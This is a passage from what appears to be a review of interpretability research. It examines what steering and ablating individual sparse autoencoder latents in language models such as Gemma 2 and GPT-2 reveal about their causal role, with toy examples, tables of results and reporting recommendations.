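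Jørgensen and Hansen attribute much of this to how latents are chosen and labelled. AxBench used labels written by a language model. Jørgensen and Hansen instead matched latents to the tags that users gave their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. For each site, they kept the 50 best matches, considering only frequent tags and latents with a large enough estimated effect on the output. They then steered Gemma 2 9B by setting one latent to a fixed value and keeping the error term. On several sites, the scores came close to AxBench's score for LoRA, a method that trains a small set of additional weights, but prompting still did better.

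However, several things changed at once. AxBench used one steering strength for all latents, while Jørgensen and Hansen used cross-validation to choose the best of 20 strengths for each latent. Their concepts may also have been easier. Prompting scored higher on the new labels than on the old ones, possibly because the new ones are simpler. LoRA might also have scored higher on the new concepts, but its score comes from the original benchmark. The results therefore do not show that SAEs would match LoRA on the same concepts.

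An easier set of concepts cannot fully explain the results, because steering with latents nearly matched prompting on the rating for including the concept, whereas a large gap remained with the old labels. Removing the filter for effects on the output made little difference, so a good match between a latent and a tag was often enough to find a latent that steers. SAEs with more active latents per token steered about as well as very sparse ones.

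Because it keeps only the 50 best matches, this experiment tests a narrower claim than the experiments on refusal or on country and continent. It shows that some latents can steer towards the concepts they match, but the SAE may have no latent for the particular concept a researcher needs. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering as controlled damage to the model and consider it more useful for checking a latent's label than for controlling a model in practice.

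## What an intervention on one latent shows about the model

Jørgensen and Hansen found latents that steer a model towards the concept in their label, and almost any latent changes the output somehow if an experimenter edits it strongly enough. It is tempting to conclude that the model itself uses such a latent to represent the concept. That conclusion combines four claims, and each needs its own evidence:

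| Claim | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Editing the latent changes the output. | The output differs between a run with the edit and a run without it. |
| The model uses the latent's direction on natural inputs. | Ablating the latent where it is naturally active changes the output more than ablating random latents that are equally active. |
| The latent carries all of the concept. | After the ablation, the model behaves as if the concept were absent. |
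| The latent is the model's own variable. | Giving the latent its value from another input changes the output as that variable would, even on inputs where related concepts take different values. |

### Why an effect on the output is not enough

Suppose a model's output depends only on the second coordinate of a two-dimensional activation, so y = h₂, and an SAE has a latent with the decoder direction (0.8, 0.6). Raising this latent by 1 raises y by 0.6, while the larger change, 0.8 in h₁, has no effect. The output would rise by the same amount even if h₂ were zero on every natural input, in which case the model's normal outputs would never depend on the latent's direction.

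In a large model, nearly every direction passes this test. Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 dimensions, so a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of about 1/48 with any one direction that later layers read. Steering along the random direction with a strength of 48 therefore typically moves the activation by about 1 along the direction those layers read.

Ablation is better evidence that the model uses a latent, because it removes something that was present on a natural input. But a null result proves little. As in the planar example, ablating a latent that is zero changes nothing, even if the error term contains the concept and the model relies on it. An effect can also mislead, since most of the damage from Delisle and Tan's ablations in GPT-2 came from disturbing the cancellation between two latents.

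A latent can have the right direction and a real effect but carry only part of a concept. Let y = h₂ = 3, where the latent contributes 2, another latent 0.5 and the error term 0.5. Ablating the latent lowers y to 1, so a third of the concept remains. If the model's behaviour depends only on whether y is above 0.8, the ablation doesn't change it, and the experimenter might wrongly conclude that the latent plays no role.

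A latent may not correspond to a single variable of the model, even if it fully reconstructs the activations on the training text. Suppose the model stores two quantities a and b in separate coordinates, h = (a, b), and uses a to choose a verb and b to choose a pronoun. If a and b are equal in all the training text, an SAE needs only one latent, along (1, 1)/√2. Ablating it on such text sets both quantities to zero, as if they were a single variable. But on an unusual input with a = 1 and b = 0, the latent contributes (0.5, 0.5), so ablating it leaves (0.5, −0.5). This halves a and also makes b negative, although b was zero on this input.

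### What observed activations leave open

Researchers usually find candidate latents by running the model on many prompts and ranking latents by how closely their activations follow a behaviour. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen prove that such an observational ranking generally cannot determine what editing a latent will do.

Suppose, for example, that two prompts have the activations (1, 0) and (3, 0) and the outputs 1 and 3. The functions y = h₁ and y = h₁ + 5h₂ both fit these prompts exactly. Steering by 1 along (0, 1) changes the output by 0 under the first function and by 5 under the second, and no statistic computed from the two prompts can determine which is right. The general proof likewise adds a term that is zero on all observed activations but has a slope in some direction in which they never differ. If the average edit has any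 component outside the span of the differences between observed activations, its effect could be any number, positive or negative.

How much this matters depends on the number of prompts. Guo, Li and Chen analyse prompts in groups of at most eleven that share a task, answer and length. The differences between eleven activations span at most ten dimensions. In their data, nearly the whole length of a typical steering edit lies outside that span, but groups this small almost guarantee that result. Even in GPT-2, which has 768 dimensions, a random direction would have about 99% of its squared length outside a given ten-dimensional subspace. A large and varied set of prompts would leave fewer directions outside the span.

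The proof also treats the model as an unknown function, while a researcher who has the weights can calculate the slope. For an edit Δ(h) and an output F(h), here the log-probability of the correct answer, the estimated effect is

α = average of Δ(h) · ∇F(h)

This takes one backward pass per prompt. Guo, Li and Chen call α the attribution and compare it with what a linear probe would predict. The probe is a regression of the output on the activation's component along the latent's decoder direction, at the last token. Multiplying its slope by the average size of the edit gives a predicted change. The gap between this prediction and α splits exactly into three terms:

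- The Stein residual is the difference between the slope of a regression across prompts and the model's average slope at each prompt. If y = h³ and the prompts have h = −1, 0 and 1, the regression slope is 1 but the average local slope is 2.
- The omitted-variable term arises when other parts of the activation vary together with the latent's direction and the edit does not move them in the same way. If both coordinates always have the same value and the model reads only the second, a regression on the first has a slope of 1, yet editing the first coordinate changes nothing.
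- The edit-gradient covariance arises when the edit is larger on prompts where the model is more sensitive to it. Suppose a latent is 0 on one prompt and 2 on another, and the output's slope along its direction is 0 on the first and 1 on the second. Ablation lowers the output by 1 on average, while multiplying the average edit by the average slope predicts a fall of only 0.5. This term is zero for steering, which makes the same edit on every prompt.

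Guo, Li and Chen measured the gap in GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama-3.1-8B, with one SAE per model and eleven tasks such as recalling capitals or subtracting numbers. All edits kept the error term. For latents selected by an observational test, the attribution for steering was typically 2.8% to 4.6% as large as the probe's slope. When they ablated single latents, the gradient on each prompt predicted the sign of the effect in 91% to 97% of cases with any effect, while the probe predicted it in 17% to 35%.

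The probe's score looks worse than guessing partly because a prediction of zero counts as wrong. The probe reads only the last token, so it predicts no change for a latent that is active only on earlier tokens. In GPT-2 and the Gemma models, about a third of the selected latents had a real attribution but almost no predicted change, mostly for this reason. Probes that averaged over all tokens mostly avoided this problem but still overestimated the effects.

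Predicting an ablation's effect is also easier with the gradient than with the probe, because the gradient comes from the same model and prompt as the ablation. It therefore approximates the experiment instead of predicting it from other evidence. The approximation holds for moderate edits. When the researchers steered by a latent's maximum observed activation, the attribution still had the right sign for nearly all latents. At five times that strength, the real effect differed from the attribution by more than half for most latents. A gradient would therefore probably be a poor guide to the effects of steering as strong as that used with the anger latent in GPT-2 XL.

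### Counting influential latents in wider SAEs

In *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations*, Sarkar and Deka (2026) used gradients to test whether a wider dictionary finds more latents that matter. They compared seven Gemma Scope SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, chosen to have a similar L0. A latent's score is the average size of its activation times the gradient of a measure of change in the model's output. They set a threshold that the top 2% of latents exceeded in the smallest SAE, and used the same threshold for the others.

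| | 16,384 latents | 1,048,576 latents | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width | 16,384 | 1,048,576 | 64 times |
| Latents that fire on more than 0.01% of tokens | 15,973 | 249,566 | 15.6 times |
| Latents above the attribution threshold | 328 | 1,427 | 4.35 times |

Sarkar and Deka conclude that a layer has a limited number of causal directions and that wider SAEs mostly add latents with little influence. A simpler explanation is that the activations are spread over more latents. L0 stays about the same, so with 15.6 times as many firing latents, the average one is active about a fifteenth as often. The score averages over all inputs, including those where the latent is zero, so it falls as the SAE gets wider even if each latent is just as influential when it is active. When one latent splits into several, their scores may also all fall below the threshold.

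The counts do not level off either. They drop from 328 to 171 at 65,536 latents and then rise unevenly. The last doubling of the width alone raises the count from 763 to 1,427. Sarkar and Deka fitted a curve with an upper limit to the counts from the four widest SAEs and estimated the limit at 1,990, or 86% of the layer's 2,304 dimensions. The 95% interval for the limit runs from 0 to 4,225 by one method and from 545 to 5,130 by another. The number of causal directions cannot exceed the number of dimensions, so these intervals hardly narrow down the limit.

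The growth factor also depends on the threshold. At three and ten times the original threshold, the counts grow 3.1-fold and 4.4-fold, but at 0.3 and 0.1 times the original, they grow 12-fold and 21-fold. Sarkar and Deka had specified in advance that growth should stay below 10-fold at four of the five thresholds, and they report that the test failed. A second set of thresholds in their appendix, from 0.25 to 4 times the original, gives growth of only 4.0-fold to 4.7-fold, which is hard to reconcile with 12-fold growth at 0.3 times the original.

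Sarkar and Deka also report 328 influential latents in both Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B at the same width. They set the threshold separately for each model so that 2% of its 16,384 latents, or 328, exceed it. The equal counts are therefore not evidence that the two models have equally many causal directions. As Sarkar and Deka acknowledge, only the similar shape of the two score distributions is a finding.

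The controls are more informative about what a high score means. When random directions replaced the trained decoder, 225 latents still exceeded the threshold. A latent can therefore score highly even if its direction was not learned, just as almost any edit changes the output. Combining the trained decoder with a random encoder raised the count to 3,040, because it made nearly every latent active.

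The scores also correlate only weakly (0.36) with the effect of setting latents to zero, and more strongly (0.84) with the effect of exchanging activations between inputs. The weak correlation is compatible with the gradients' success in predicting signs in the other study, because it is easier to predict whether an ablation will raise or lower one answer's probability than to rank latents by the size of their effects. We cannot use a count based on gradients to determine how many latents the model's output depends on.

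### Latents with the right direction that never activate

In a toy network with known features, we can check whether the latent whose direction matches a feature also responds to it. Bal does this in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* with the network described earlier, which represents 22 features in eight dimensions. Bal uses one TopK SAE with k = 4, which recovers the features well, and another with k = 13 as a degraded example. Bal matches each feature to the latent with the closest decoder direction, ignoring sign, and counts the feature as recovered if the absolute cosine similarity is at least 0.9.

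In the good SAE, all 22 features have a match, but two of the matched latents never activate in 500 samples where the feature is present. In the degraded SAE, 18 features have a match and three of the matched latents never activate. On Windows, the same code gives 19 and four, because rounding differences decide whether one latent gets a place among the k largest. (The abstract's figure of 77% comes from an earlier run, in which most of the matches were below 0.9.)

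The two silent matches in the good SAE are very close, with cosine similarities to the features of 0.9997 and 0.9998. The network stores some features in pairs that point in opposite directions, and the SAE has learned one latent for each pair. Since a latent cannot be negative, it activates for one feature of the pair and stays at zero for the other. Requiring matches to point the same way would have removed these cases, so they result partly from how Bal defines recovery.

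The silent latents still steer very well. Ablating the latent matched to feature 8 has no effect when that feature is present, because the latent is already zero. But moving the activation backwards along the latent's decoder direction raises the network's output for feature 8 by 310 times as much as it changes the other outputs on average. This edit is equivalent to giving the latent a negative value, which the encoder can never produce. A researcher who tested only steering would conclude that the latent represents feature 8, even though it never responds to that feature.

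Bal also tested a published SAE for GPT-2 small with 83 hand-written concepts, such as beekeeping and astronomy. Because the true directions are unknown, Bal estimated each one as the difference between average activations on eight prompts with the concept and eight without it. Only seven concepts had a latent with a cosine similarity of at least 0.5 to the estimated direction, and one of those latents never activated on its concept. Across all seven, ablating the latent changed the concept's own words a median of 1.6 times as much as the words of other concepts, but the 95% interval, from 0.05 to 5.3, is too wide to show that the latents are specific to their concepts.

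One latent was the closest match for eight concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law. It may respond to something these prompts share, or the matches may only reflect noise in the estimated directions. With eight prompts on each side, chance differences are largest along the directions in which activations vary most, so a latent aligned with such a direction would be the closest match for many unrelated concepts.

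### One latent, different effects on different inputs

Ablating a latent always moves the activation along the same line, but later layers can turn that movement into different changes in the output. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, measured how much these changes vary, using three SAEs with 65,536 latents each at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. For each latent, they took up to 64 inputs on which it was active, ablated it in the spliced model, and recorded the change in the score of every possible next token. If a latent affected the output in the same way on every input, these changes would all point in about the same direction.

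The table shows the results for latents that a learned mask had selected as relevant to the country of a city.

| SAE | Latents with enough data | Changes share one direction | Changes follow another low-dimensional pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 7,715 | 5 | 14.0% |
| TopK | 1,167 | 14 | 36.3% |
| Matryoshka BatchTopK | 1,750 | 6 | 30.3% |

Only 25 of these 10,632 latents had a consistent effect on the output. Hoang and colleagues also examined latents active on nearly every example of tasks such as copying a word that had followed the same pattern earlier or applying a made-up rule. Of 239 such latents, three had a consistent effect, and most of the others showed no clear pattern.

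These figures probably exaggerate how inconsistent relevant latents are. The mask selected 12,900 latents in the ReLU SAE, about a fifth of the dictionary, and many of them may have little to do with countries. The analysis also used every input on which ablation had a measurable effect, however small, and rescaled all changes to the same length. A latent with little effect can then look inconsistent because small irregularities in the later layers dominate that effect.

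A latent whose effects differ between inputs may still be a variable of the model. For example, a latent that represents the instruction to copy the next word should raise the score of "apple" on one input and "car" on another. The inconsistency matters more for steering, because an experimenter who has seen a latent's effect on a few prompts cannot assume that it will have the same effect on others.

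Intervening on one latent may also change several concepts at once. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) generated sentences with known voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, and controlled how strongly these were correlated. They used Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, with SAEs trained on these sentences and published SAEs trained on ordinary text. When observed without intervention, the latents looked well separated, as most responded to no more than one concept. But each concept was spread over many latents, and a classifier needed at least ten of them before its accuracy levelled off.

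Steering a single latent generally changed several concepts, even with SAEs trained on text in which the concepts were uncorrelated, and even though different latents affected separate subspaces. Suppose one latent changes only the residual stream coordinate h₁ and another changes only h₂, and later layers compute sentiment as h₁ + 0.5h₂ and tense as 0.5h₁ + h₂. Each latent then changes both sentiment and tense. Latents that affect separate subspaces at one layer can therefore still affect the same concepts, depending on how later layers use those subspaces.

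Mueller and colleagues found that most methods, including classifiers trained with the correct labels, became worse at separating correlated concepts once the correlation in the training text exceeded 0.5. The example of a and b above is the extreme case, with a correlation of 1.

### Choosing latents by their effect

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) argue in *SAEs Are Good for Steering If You Select the Right Features* that steering may still work well if researchers choose latents by their effect on the output instead of by what activates them. According to Hoang and colleagues, the paper distinguishes latents that mainly capture patterns in the input from latents with an understandable effect on the output. Mueller and colleagues cite its finding that different latents detect and control a concept, and therefore use gradients to choose which latents to steer. The latents they chose still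 affected other concepts, so choosing latents with a strong effect on one concept does not ensure that they leave others alone.

Guo, Li and Chen give further evidence for choosing latents by effect. In 28 comparisons across their four models, they steered each candidate latent at its maximum observed activation and identified the one with the largest response. Attribution ranked this latent first in 16 comparisons, the observational importance score in three and the probe's slope in one. They also ablated sets of up to ten latents per task on new prompts. Sets chosen by attribution had larger average effects than sets chosen by correlation, rank tests or the probe's slope in every model and task. They also had larger effects than sets chosen by the importance score in every model except Gemma-2-2B.

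They planned this comparison of sets only after they had seen the overall results. It also rewards an effect of any kind. On the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", Gemma-2-9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 34.9%. Ablating the latent that the importance score ranked first hardly changes this, while ablating the one ranked 23rd raises it to 40.3%. The latent with the larger effect was therefore holding the correct answer back. (They chose this example because it showed such a contrast, so it illustrates the problem without showing how common it is.)

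Jørgensen and Hansen's latents steered the model about as well without a filter for effects on the output, so choosing latents by effect is not always necessary. But their latents closely matched familiar topics, and a latent that activates on a topic may often also promote words about it. What activates a latent could well be less closely related to its effect when the latent represents a factual attribute or a rule.

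Testing every latent on many inputs takes a lot of computing time. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, tried to predict from inexpensive measurements how cleanly a latent will steer. For 300 latents in each of four models, Duan added the decoder direction to the activation with a strength of 1 and measured two things:

- Stability is how closely the changes in the output line up across different inputs, ignoring whether they point forwards or backwards.
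- Collateral spread is how many latents of a later SAE change noticeably, relative to the size of the effect on the output.

The predictors included how close the latent's decoder direction is to those of other latents, how often the latent is active at the same time as others, and which output tokens its direction directly promotes. Together they predicted clean steering better than how often or how strongly the latent activates. On new latents and new text, the latents predicted to be clean were better on both stability and collateral spread in GPT-2, only on stability in Pythia-70M, and only on collateral spread in Llama-3.1-8B. In Gemma-2-2B the benefit was partial.

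The crowding of decoder directions best predicted collateral spread in GPT-2, but in Pythia-70M the best predictor was the direct effect on output tokens. Screening latents with such predictors can reduce the number to test, but researchers would have to refit the screen for each model and SAE. A latent's effect can also be stable without being the one they want.

### Comparing selected latents with random ones

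Ablating any group of active latents does some damage, so a drop in performance needs a control. Hoang and colleagues used a good control when they tested the latents that are active throughout their copying, rule and translation tasks. They ablated each group at the last token, kept the error term, and compared the effect with that of ablating 20 random groups of the same size, whose latents were active about as often and as strongly as the selected ones. Before ablation, the model answered all test examples correctly.

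| SAE and task | Latents ablated | Accuracy without selected latents | Accuracy without random latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, finding the label that goes with certain words | 9 | 18.4% | 93.6% |
| Matryoshka BatchTopK, applying made-up rules | 20 | 17.9% | 92.1% |
| TopK, translating words | 14 | 72.9% | 98.2% |
| ReLU, copying from an earlier pattern | 5 | 95.7% | 98.3% |

Intervening on the selected latents harmed performance more than intervening on the random ones in all twelve combinations of SAE and task, though the difference in the last row is small. These results are strong evidence that the model uses the selected groups of latents on the inputs tested, but they do not show that each latent is necessary, or what it represents. Latents that are active on nearly every example could maintain something general that the task depends on, such as the format of the answer.

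In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, Rodrigues and Kang (2026) examined a network with 27 million parameters that solves puzzles by repeatedly updating two internal states. Linear classifiers could read constraints, such as whether a Sudoku row contains a repeated digit, from these states with about 90% accuracy. But removing the classifiers' directions harmed the solutions no more than removing random directions did.

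Ablating SAE latents had larger effects. But ablating the top-ranked latents did not consistently have a larger effect than ablating random groups of the same size, either across tasks or once the groups were large, and removing the top 50 did no more damage than removing 50 random ones. Rodrigues and Kang take this to mean that the model spreads its computation over the whole activation rather than relying on a few important latents. The result could also arise because the ranking favoured the wrong latents, or because removing 50 latents at once pushes the activation so far from its normal range that the choice of latents matters little. Comparing groups of different sizes helps test the second explanation, because removing fewer latents disturbs the activation less.

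Without the random groups, a drop in accuracy from ablating the top 50 latents would have looked like evidence that those latents were special.

### What a causal claim should report

Researchers making a causal claim about a latent should first specify the edit: the layer and tokens, the number of latents, the new values and how they compare with the latents' normal values. Steering far above the normal range shows what the model can be made to do, while ablation at natural values is evidence about what it does without intervention. Researchers should measure the effect on different prompts from those they used to find the latents. Guo, Li and Chen also propose reporting how much of the edit lies outside the span of the observed activations. Almost all of the edit will lie outside that span when the set of prompts is small, so this measure is more informative for a large set.

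The kind of edit should match the intended use. Monitoring a model for a concept requires a latent that activates whenever the concept is present, while steering requires a direction that changes the model's behaviour in the intended way. The opposite pairs in the toy network meet one of these requirements and completely fail the other. Checking how often a latent is active when its concept is present only requires running the encoder, and would have revealed all of Bal's silent matches before any ablation. Bal also advises repeating such tests whenever someone retrains the SAE, because a latent's effect is specific to one trained dictionary.

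Experimenters should also report whether the edit kept the error term. Hoang and colleagues kept it when they measured accuracy but not when they measured the direction of a latent's effects. For direction, they compared two spliced runs that both lacked the error term, so the damage from splicing partly cancels, but later layers are nonlinear and may respond differently to the same edit when they start from ĥ instead of h. The two results therefore describe the latents under different conditions. Experimenters can check whether this matters by repeating the direction measurement with the error term in place.

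Random controls should match the selected latents in number and in how often and how strongly they activate. As in comparisons with DAS, the controls should also account for the search that selected the latents, for example by repeating it on a dictionary with random decoder directions. With such a decoder, 225 latents exceeded Sarkar and Deka's threshold, so a latent can score highly even when its decoder direction is random.

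To support a claim that a latent carries a concept, researchers need to measure how much of the concept remains in the model after ablation. For example, when Dalili and Mahdavi removed the subspace for months from Mistral-7B, the model still gave month names a substantial probability, which suggests that it has other sources for the same information.

Ablating a latent's decoder direction removes the latent's own contribution and also what other latents and the error term contribute along that direction. Comparing this with ablating the latent alone therefore helps to locate such a remainder. In the example with y = 3, ablating the latent leaves 1. If its decoder direction is (0, 1), ablating that direction leaves nothing, so the remainder was on the same line. If the behaviour survives both ablations in a real model, the information may lie along other directions, or later layers may be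 compensating for the loss.
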